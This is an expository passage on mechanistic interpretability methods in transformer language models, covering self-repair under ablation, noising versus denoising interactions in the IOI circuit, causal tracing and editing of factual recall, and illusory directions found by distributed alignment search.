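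McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared each layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with its total effect, which also includes the responses of later layers. If later layers only built on earlier ones, replacing a layer's output should lower that logit by at least the layer's direct effect, but the drop was usually smaller.

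In one example from Chinchilla 7B, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. This self-repair was strongest when middle layers were removed, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, although dropout may still encourage it in GPT-2.

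Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in many later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

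Some of the repair came from small sets of neurons that normally oppose the head's output and ease off when the head is gone. Some involved no component responding at all. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scaling factor proportional to the stream's length, in a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what is left. For a head with no later components to respond to it,

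$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation. Take a logit of 10, a head that contributes 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they capped extreme values to get that figure and treat it as a rough guide.

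### How the ablation affects measured repair

The amount of rescaling can depend on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scaling factor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head had been helping. No attention or MLP layer reads that head's output, so only the rescaling could have caused this increase. But the three replacements had similar effects on a head in GPT-2 small. Rushing and Nanda advise either holding the scaling factor fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

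Rescaling does not explain most of the backup effect in IOI, however. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the scaling factors fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found repair without any ablation. It stored the weights of some attention heads in Pythia-410M at 4-bit precision, so the heads still ran but were less accurate, and the rest of the model partly made up for the loss.

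Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that zero, mean and resample ablation all shift a component along one scale, but by amounts that nobody has chosen. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a matching false one. Suppose a neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner. Replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

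$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

The dose is 1 for the normal activation, 0 for the neutral midpoint and −1 for the partner's activation. If, for example, the normal activation is 6 and the partner's is 4, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −5, which goes well past removing the signal (0) or even reversing it (−1).

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how 81 parts of later layers responded to different doses. Between doses of 1 and −1, 68 of them responded roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that waited until the signal disappeared would stay flat and then jump. Of these 68, 52 pushed more towards the right answer as the signal weakened. On IOI, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal. They conclude that self-repair happens mostly because parts that already oppose the signal in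 the intact model oppose it less as it weakens, rather than because a spare part switches on. Their main evidence comes from one true-or-false task, but the IOI backups' initial contribution of 0.57 also suggests that those backups, as a group, were not fully dormant.

### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general account of why noising and denoising disagree. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted prompt and $M$ a component. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the value of the metric when the model runs on the clean prompt but $M$ has its corrupted activation. Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

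$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

The difference between them is the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

Noising therefore measures NIE = PIE + INT, while denoising measures only PIE. The interaction, INT, is positive if the component matters more when the rest of the model is clean, and negative if it matters less.

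For the gates, the output is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. In the table, A is the component and B is the rest of the model. The last column shows two components whose effects add.

| | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean, $Y(a)$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only A clean, $Y(a', M(a))$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B clean, $Y(a, M(a'))$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both corrupted, $Y(a')$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
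| NIE (noising) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| PIE (denoising) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| INT | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In a transformer, the residual stream carries the outputs of other components past each component. When an experimenter patches one head, the outputs carried past it still reflect the original prompt. Later layers process the patched output together with these other outputs, and because those layers are nonlinear, the head's effect generally depends on what the other outputs contain.

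A simple case shows why the size of the change matters. Suppose later layers multiply the component's value $m$ by the bypass's value $b$, and the corrupted values are $m'$ and $b'$. Then

$$\text{INT} = mb - mb' - m'b + m'b' = (m - m')(b - b')$$

The AND gate is this product with values of 0 and 1. An OR gate is $m + b - mb$, so its interaction has the opposite sign. For a real model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

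$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the component's output and the bypass between the two prompts, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the metric over the states between them. The interaction disappears if one of the changes is zero or if the two effects simply add, but a trained transformer rarely meets either condition exactly. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted activations, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

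Compiled models are a poor test for this problem. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, the interaction was practically zero for every component, because Tracr stores each variable separately and each operation reads only the variables it needs.

### How far the rankings diverge

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by noising and by denoising on several tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

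| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word from singular to plural or back | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | Names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One gendered word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | Year replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
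| Greater-than | Year replaced | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Agreement is highest when the two prompts are most alike, as expected from the formula. The next table gives the scores of some individual heads for IOI in GPT-2 small. Each score is an average over 1,000 pairs of prompts in which the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. Heads are ranked from 1 (most helpful) to 144.

| Head | Class | Noising (rank) | Denoising (rank) | INT |
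|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.29 (12) | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.47 (142) | 1.09 (2) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.11 (20) | 0.48 (4) | −0.37 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | −0.02 (128) | 0.08 (12) | −0.10 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.21 (1) | −0.02 (133) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.08 (2) | 0.02 (19) | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.54 (5) | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 |
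| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.45 (7) | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 (144) | −1.61 (144) | 0.37 |

Restoring head 9.9 alone recovers more of the logit difference than restoring any other head, but removing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.29. Removing head 9.6, a name mover, even improves the model's performance, so when heads are ranked by the effect of noising, that head lands just above the two negative name movers at the bottom.

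Copy suppression probably accounts for some of this gap. The corrupted prompt does not contain "Mary", so the negative heads have no earlier "Mary" to attend to when a name mover's clean output is restored. In the clean run, they suppress "Mary", and they suppress it less when a name mover is removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads show the opposite pattern. All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only head 5.5 does under denoising. No name repeats in the corrupted prompt, and restoring one early head's signal does little while the other heads in the chain are still corrupted. S-inhibition head 8.6 falls from first place under noising to 133rd under denoising, probably for the same reason that Zhang and Nanda's denoising experiments missed the S-inhibition heads when the corrupted prompt lacked "Mary".

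Noising results also depend on the choice of prompt. If the names were swapped throughout the sentence, noising would leave all four induction heads, including head 5.5, out of the top 26. The repeated name stays in the same position after the swap, so a head that mainly encodes that position gives nearly the same output for both prompts.

### Which heads depend on each other

A head's interaction score covers the whole bypass, so it does not show which other heads are involved. To find out, Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed heads in pairs and groups. The cross-interaction of A and B is the change in A's noising effect once B is gone:

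$$\text{effect of removing both} = \text{NIE}(A) + \text{NIE}(B) + \text{xINT}(A, B)$$

xINT has the opposite sign to INT for both gates. Under OR, each component matters more once the other is removed, so xINT is +1. Under AND, removing the second component has no further effect, so xINT is −1.

All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head had negative cross-interactions. This supports Wang and colleagues' account, in which the early heads feed the S-inhibition heads. The results for the backup heads were mixed. Removing all three name movers raised the noising effect of backup head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from hurting the model by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But the effects of heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, three of the four that most resemble name movers, hardly changed.

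The results for those three heads do not necessarily contradict the original study, because Wang and colleagues selected the backups by their direct effect on the output after a mean ablation, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues used resample ablation and let later components respond. But a negative interaction score is not enough to identify a head that takes over the name movers' role.

A positive cross-interaction does not prove that two heads are substitutes either. Removing the negative name mover 10.7 improves the logit difference by 1.25 when head 8.6 is present, but by only 0.62 when head 8.6 is also removed. The pair therefore has a positive cross-interaction, as under OR. This is probably because the name movers copy "Mary" less without head 8.6, so head 10.7 has less to suppress.

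Groups of heads also interact. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact. When the circuit is ablated, they favour the wrong name, and ablating them too raises the logit difference by 1.08. Their measured contribution therefore changes sign depending on whether the circuit is intact, and their cross-interaction with the circuit is −2.52.

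The greater-than task in GPT-2 small provides a smaller example. Ablating MLP layer 1 lowers the metric by 0.37 and ablating layer 2 lowers it by 0.52, but ablating both lowers it by 1.11, more than the sum of the separate effects. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other under both mean and resample ablation.

### Why neither ranking is correct

Noising scores a head while everything else is clean, and denoising scores it while everything else is corrupted. In the IOI results, noising underrates the name movers and several backups, and denoising underrates the early heads that the name movers indirectly rely on. Averaging the two scores would give A and B 0.5 each under both gates. Neither would look useless, but the average wouldn't show whether one can replace the other or both are required.

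Rushing and Nanda see this as only a limited problem for finding circuits, because self-repair is usually partial and the most important components have such large effects that they still stand out when much of the effect is hidden. They worry more about borderline components. Head 9.6 shows that a central component can also end up at the wrong end of a ranking, at least with this corruption.

Testing combinations directly soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and the 26 heads of the circuit alone have about 67 million subsets. *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids this by removing one chosen group and measuring how much more each remaining head matters. But the researcher has to know which group to remove. When the method started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, its AUC for picking out the backup heads fell from 0.94 to about 0.40, no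 better than chance.

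## Where is factual recall located when the corruption method changes?

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a denoising method they called causal tracing to find where the 48-layer GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. The corrupted run keeps the words of the prompt but adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. Later researchers repeated the experiment with other corruptions and did not always find the same layers.

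### Causal tracing

Causal tracing uses the three runs of activation patching. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The corrupted run adds Gaussian noise to the embedding of every subject token, with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. The third run adds the same noise but restores the residual stream at one token and one layer to its clean value.

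The indirect effect of the restored vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts the model knew, with ten noise samples for each. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half the loss.

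The residual stream in layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have written, so this result does not show which components supplied the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention layers recovered only up to 1.6. The MLP window with the largest effect was centred on layer 17 and covered layers 13 to 22.

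In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a token's residual stream at one layer but froze that token's MLP outputs at their noised values. Restoring a low layer then had little effect, so its earlier effect must have depended on the MLP layers above it. Restoring a higher layer worked almost as well as before. Freezing attention instead of the MLPs produced no such difference between low and high layers.

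Meng et al. (2022) concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies those facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

Meng and colleagues found the same pattern when they matched the noise to the mean and covariance of real token vectors, used uniform noise, or also corrupted the token after the subject. But they never replaced the subject with another one. The decisive token was usually the last one in the subject, but they found exceptions, such as "Windows" when the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player.

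### Replacing the subject

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with real subjects in the corrupted prompts. They built 145 pairs of prompts from the original data, each pair having the same number of tokens but different answers, like the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum pair. They used each prompt once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. They then restored five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token.

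Noise again produced a clear peak near layer 16. The peak largely disappeared when the subjects were swapped instead, whether the metric was probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. GPT-2 large also showed a more pronounced peak with noise.

Some of this difference may be legitimate, because the two corruptions remove different information. After a swap, the subject is still a landmark, but noise can also hide that the subject is a landmark at all. An MLP layer that supplies this more general information could therefore matter under noise but not under a swap.

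Noise may also disrupt how the model normally works. Zhang and Nanda suspected this on the IOI task, where noise split the name movers' attention between the two names but a swap did not.

The greater-than task gave them further reason for doubt. They detected head 8.11 with all three metrics when they replaced tokens, but with none when they added noise. They detected head 6.1 only with noise, and it looked helpful when measured by probability but harmful when measured by logit difference.

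The evidence of disruption comes from other tasks and a smaller model, so none of this proves that the peak in GPT-2 XL is an artefact. Zhang and Nanda say they do not claim that the noise results are illusory or overly inflated.

Zhang and Nanda found the reverse pattern in an arithmetic experiment. They gave GPT-J two worked sums followed by a third to complete, and restored single MLP layers at the last token. For addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers in the third sum with random ones concentrated the effect in particular layers up to four times as sharply as adding noise did. For multiplication, the two corruptions gave nearly the same result. Noise therefore doesn't always exaggerate localisation, and it is hard to predict when it will. They recommend replacing tokens where possible, and using noise only where no suitable replacement exists.

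### Windows of layers

Restoring several layers together also made the peak higher. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects over the same window. With noise and probability, as in the original study, the joint method gave these peaks relative to the sum:

| Layers in the window | Joint peak divided by summed peak |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
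| 10 | 1.59 |

If each layer contributed independently, the ratio would be 1. Something like an AND gate would produce a larger joint effect. When an experimenter restores only layer 15, the later MLP layers still receive a partly noised residual stream and add corrupted outputs. Restoring the whole window removes those outputs too. The layers may also jointly perform a computation that none of them can do alone. Zhang and Nanda suggest both explanations but do not separate them.

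In either case, the effect comes from patching the whole window of layers together. The peak "at layer 17" in the original study came from patching ten layers at once, about a fifth of the model. Patching single layers gives only a weak peak around layer 15. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single-layer patching first.

Similar ambiguity can arise within one layer. Mixture-of-experts models replace the usual MLP layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) still corrupted the subject with Gaussian noise, but restored outputs at the last token of the prompt. In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, they selected layer 44, where one of the 128 experts accounted for 51.4% of the average recovery. In Mixtral, which sends each token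 to two of eight experts, they selected layer 19. The expert they singled out recovered less than the other active expert, but the active pair did better than other pairs. Restoring a layer's output therefore cannot show whether a single expert is responsible.

### Tracing with optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose a third corruption method, which replaces the subject's token vectors with a constant. They train the constant to keep the model as accurate as possible when the clean output of the component under study is restored. They fitted the constants in GPT-2 XL on 60% of their facts and tested them on the rest.

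On the test facts, the right answer had an average probability of 30.6% in clean runs, 12.3% under noise and 8.7% under optimal ablation. Noise leaves some information about the subject in place, whereas optimal ablation replaces the subject with a constant that carries none. Optimal ablation therefore lowers the probability more, even though the constant is chosen to limit the damage.

The constant also localised the effect of attention at the last token of the prompt more sharply than noise did. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no window of five layers recovered more than 20.2% under noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7%, compared with 7.0% under noise. Layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% when restored alone, so there was less need to restore several layers together.

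Noise thus made many attention layers look slightly responsible and understated the role of a few important ones. This supports Meng and colleagues' claim that later attention layers move the fact to the end of the prompt. It does not settle the dispute about the MLP peak, because these figures concern attention.

### The sports-players circuit

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied a narrower kind of recall in Pythia 2.8B, where the model had to identify which of three sports an athlete plays. Their proposed circuit could still do the task when they mean-ablated the edges outside it. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced the activations on those edges with activations from other prompts, accuracy fell to zero, probably because of spoofing.

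This would be a serious failure if the circuit were meant to do the whole task alone, but Nanda and colleagues only wanted to find where the model looks up the athlete's sport. Miller and colleagues also ran a better test of that claim, in which they ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact. Performance collapsed under both replacements. The proposed location is therefore necessary for the task, even though it is not sufficient when the rest of the model carries misleading signals.

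### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues also tested their account by changing the model's weights. They treated the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a memory that turns a key vector $k$ into a value $Wk$. To replace one fact, they computed a key $k_*$ for the subject, used gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and set

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

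where $C$ is estimated from keys in Wikipedia text and helps limit interference with other facts. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat W k_* = Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, so the subject now retrieves the new value. This method, rank-one model editing (ROME), worked well at the layers that tracing had suggested.

But editing also works at other layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and traced each one through the model's MLP layers. Many of the facts appeared to lie outside the layers that editing methods usually target. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at different layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in that answer's probability it achieved. The average score was 99% at layer 6, the default, and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last.

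The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages need care because when nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other measures of success, including paraphrased prompts, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of adding noise. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a noised subject. Even in this task, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

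"Does Localization Inform Editing?" argues that causal tracing shows where the model's representations carry factual information, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. It does not conclude that tracing is invalid. Because the editing method ROME optimises the new value, an edit can override information from other layers and might use a pathway that is normally dormant. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model originally stored the fact in that layer.

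In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) converted GPT-2 XL's residual stream into token scores at each layer. They saw the first sign of South Africa as Elon Musk's birthplace at layer 39. After they edited layer 17 to make the answer "Germany", that word was already the top token at layer 24. The edited model gave the requested answer, but seemingly by a different process from the original model's.

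### Evidence from newer models

The location found by tracing can also depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applied noise-based tracing to 17 models. Restoration mostly pointed to early MLP layers in GPT and Llama models, but early attention layers appeared to play a large role in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen.

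Next, after restoring the residual stream, they returned the outputs of the layers where the effects were most concentrated to their noised values. The table shows how much of the restoration effect this removed.

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

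Severing therefore pointed to MLP layers in all four models. A third test zeroed the outputs of five neighbouring layers at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens still related to the subject. In this test, early attention was again important in the two Qwen-based models.

Choe and colleagues trust the third test and argue that severing fails to suppress attention because information can take other routes. But zeroing five layers is drastic and may have side effects. All the results could also be correct if clean attention output can repair a noised run but is unnecessary once the residual stream is clean.

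Other evidence supports the original site more directly. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Noise-based tracing pointed to early-to-middle layers at the last subject token, as did a gradient-based analysis and one that disabled MLP layers.

Tracing can still locate the same fact in different layers when the prompt's wording changes. In GPT-2 XL, Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how they phrased the prompt. They present too few such cases to show how common the problem is.

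Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, replaced each subject with a real one of the same type, such as Bill Gates for Angela Merkel, instead of adding noise. They tested 2,000 facts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The earliest layer after which they could freeze the subject's residual stream without changing the answer was, on average, layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. Both are proportionally earlier than the peak in GPT-2 XL, but the comparison is rough because they measured when the subject needs no more processing, while the GPT-2 XL peak shows which MLP layers can repair a corrupted run.

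Next, Hochman and colleagues searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process the subject, while the skipped layers received activations from the other subject. Most facts needed several layers, and the sets often had gaps. In about 80% of cases, the search also found an alternative set, usually deeper in the model. They therefore argue that it is simplistic to say specific MLP layers store facts. It remains unclear whether the model normally uses the alternative sets.

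The replacement value affected these alternatives too. When Hochman and colleagues fed the skipped layers the subject's own most recent state instead of another subject's activations, the main sets hardly changed, but the alternative sets ended later. On average, they ended at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9 in Llama, and at 20.9 instead of 18.1 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues suspect that conflicting information from another subject forces the model to compute the answer earlier.

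## Can patching a direction work through a pathway the model does not use?

Most of the patches described so far replaced the whole output of a head or layer. That output is a vector with many dimensions and can carry several pieces of information at once, so researchers often patch a single direction within it to find the part that carries one of them. They usually use gradient descent to find a direction whose patch has the desired effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a search can return a direction that controls the answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. They called this an interpretability illusion, but several developers of the main search method rejected that label.

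### Patching a direction

Let $h$ be a component's activation on the current prompt, $h'$ its activation on another prompt, and $v$ a vector of length 1. The dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $v$. Patching $v$ replaces this one number with its value on the other prompt:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Patching along $v$ leaves the components of $h$ orthogonal to $v$ unchanged. To patch a $k$-dimensional subspace, researchers compute $h + VV^\top(h' - h)$, where the columns of $V$ are an orthonormal basis for the subspace. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that patching a single neuron is the special case in which $v$ lies along that neuron's axis.

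Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the subspace by training. The researcher starts with a hypothesis, for example that the model keeps track of which name came first. For each pair of prompts, the hypothesis predicts what the model should answer if that one variable took its value from the other prompt. DAS then learns a rotation matrix $R$, which expresses the activation in new coordinates, and swaps the first $k$ of them. In the notation used here, the formula in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) becomes

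$$h_{\text{patched}} = R^{-1}\big(P R h' + (I - P) R h\big)$$

where $P$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. Gradient descent adjusts $R$, but not the model's own weights, to make the predicted answers more likely. With $k = 1$, this is the same patch as before, and $v$ is the first row of $R$.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes DAS as testing whether a hypothesis reproduces the model's behaviour under a specified family of interventions. This test does not establish whether the model uses the same subspace when nobody intervenes.

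### How an ignored direction can drive a dormant one

Patching a direction changes the answer only if the activations on the two prompts differ along it, since otherwise there is nothing to transfer. Later layers must also respond to changes along that direction. A direction that the model uses to carry the information has both properties, but Makelov and colleagues point out that a direction can also get them from two unrelated sources.

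Let $n$ and $d$ be unit vectors at right angles. The prompts differ along $n$, but all later layers ignore it. Along $d$ the prompts do not differ, but the answer would change if something moved the activation that way, so $d$ is a dormant direction. Patching either one alone does nothing. Now take the direction halfway between them, $v = (n + d)/\sqrt{2}$, and write $\Delta = h' - h$ for the difference between the two activations. Since $d \cdot \Delta = 0$,

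$$v \cdot \Delta = \frac{n \cdot \Delta}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + \tfrac{1}{2}(n \cdot \Delta)(n + d)$$

The next step in the network multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$. This matrix ignores $n$, so $Wn = 0$ and

$$W h_{\text{patched}} = W h + \tfrac{1}{2}(n \cdot \Delta)\, W d$$

The difference along $n$ determines how far the patch moves the activation along $d$, and this movement changes the output. For a mixture $v = \cos\alpha\, n + \sin\alpha\, d$, the movement along $d$ is $\cos\alpha \sin\alpha\,(n \cdot \Delta)$, which is largest at 45 degrees, when $v$ contains equal shares of $n$ and $d$.

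Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units have activations $h = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$. The first unit does not affect the output because its weight is 0. The second has a weight of 2 but is dormant, because its activation is zero for every input. The third passes $x$ to the output. The table shows what happens when the current input is $x = 1$ and the patch comes from $x' = 5$.

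| Direction patched | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two activations have components $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$ along the direction. The difference is $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(4/\sqrt{2}) \cdot (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2} = (2, 2, 0)$. The output is then $0 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5$, the same as if the patch had replaced the third unit's value. But the third unit still holds 1, and the second holds 2, a value it does not have on any input.

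### A direction in MLP layer 8

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a trained model, GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. MLP layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and the S-inhibition heads signal which name position to avoid. But Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained a one-dimensional DAS direction on the layer's hidden neurons at the last token.

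They patched between prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with the first two names swapped. If a patch transfers the position signal, the name movers should look in the wrong place and the model should answer "John". The main measure was the fractional logit difference decrease,

$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{LD_{\text{patched}}}{LD_{\text{normal}}}$$

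which is 0% if the patch does nothing and 100% if it leaves the two names level. They also reported interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a template that the training prompts had not.

| What they patched in MLP layer 8 | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
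| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its ignored part only | 0% | 0.0% |

The layer has 3,072 hidden neurons, and its output matrix $W$ maps their activations to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space therefore have no effect on the layer's output. These dimensions form the null space of $W$, and the dimensions at right angles to them form its row space. Any direction $v$ in the hidden space is the sum of an ignored part $v_n$ in the null space and a connected part $v_r$ in the row space, so $v = v_n + v_r$.

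Patching $v$ changes the layer's output by

$$(v_n \cdot \Delta + v_r \cdot \Delta)\, W v_r$$

The ignored part cannot change the output by itself, but it contributes to the bracket, which determines how strongly the patch pushes along the connected part. Patching the connected part alone removes that contribution. If the model used the direction, the prompts should also differ along the connected part, so patching that part alone could still produce the effect. If the connected part is dormant, the effect should mostly disappear. The effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%, so most of it depended on how the prompts differ along the ignored part, which the layer normally discards.

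Patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. A whole-layer patch sets each direction to its own value from the other prompt, so it does not activate dormant directions.

The effect also occurs with larger subspaces. Patching a 100-dimensional DAS subspace in the same layer gave an FLDD of 62%. Makelov and colleagues then split each of its basis vectors into an ignored and a connected part and patched all 200 parts as separate dimensions, which reduced the FLDD to 17%.

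They argue that such directions should exist in most MLP layers between two communicating components. Suppose the components communicate along some direction in the residual stream. The MLP layer in between reads from the residual stream, so its hidden neurons will usually reflect the signal too. Its output matrix can write in any direction, so some combination of neurons can reproduce the signal. Both conditions can hold even if the layer learned nothing about the task.

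Makelov and colleagues tested this by drawing random weights for an MLP layer, scaled so that its outputs were as large as layer 8's. They trained a DAS direction on the random layer's activations and added the change caused by the patch to the real layer's output. This lowered the logit difference more than patching the direction in the trained layer had.

### Editing a fact where the model does not store it

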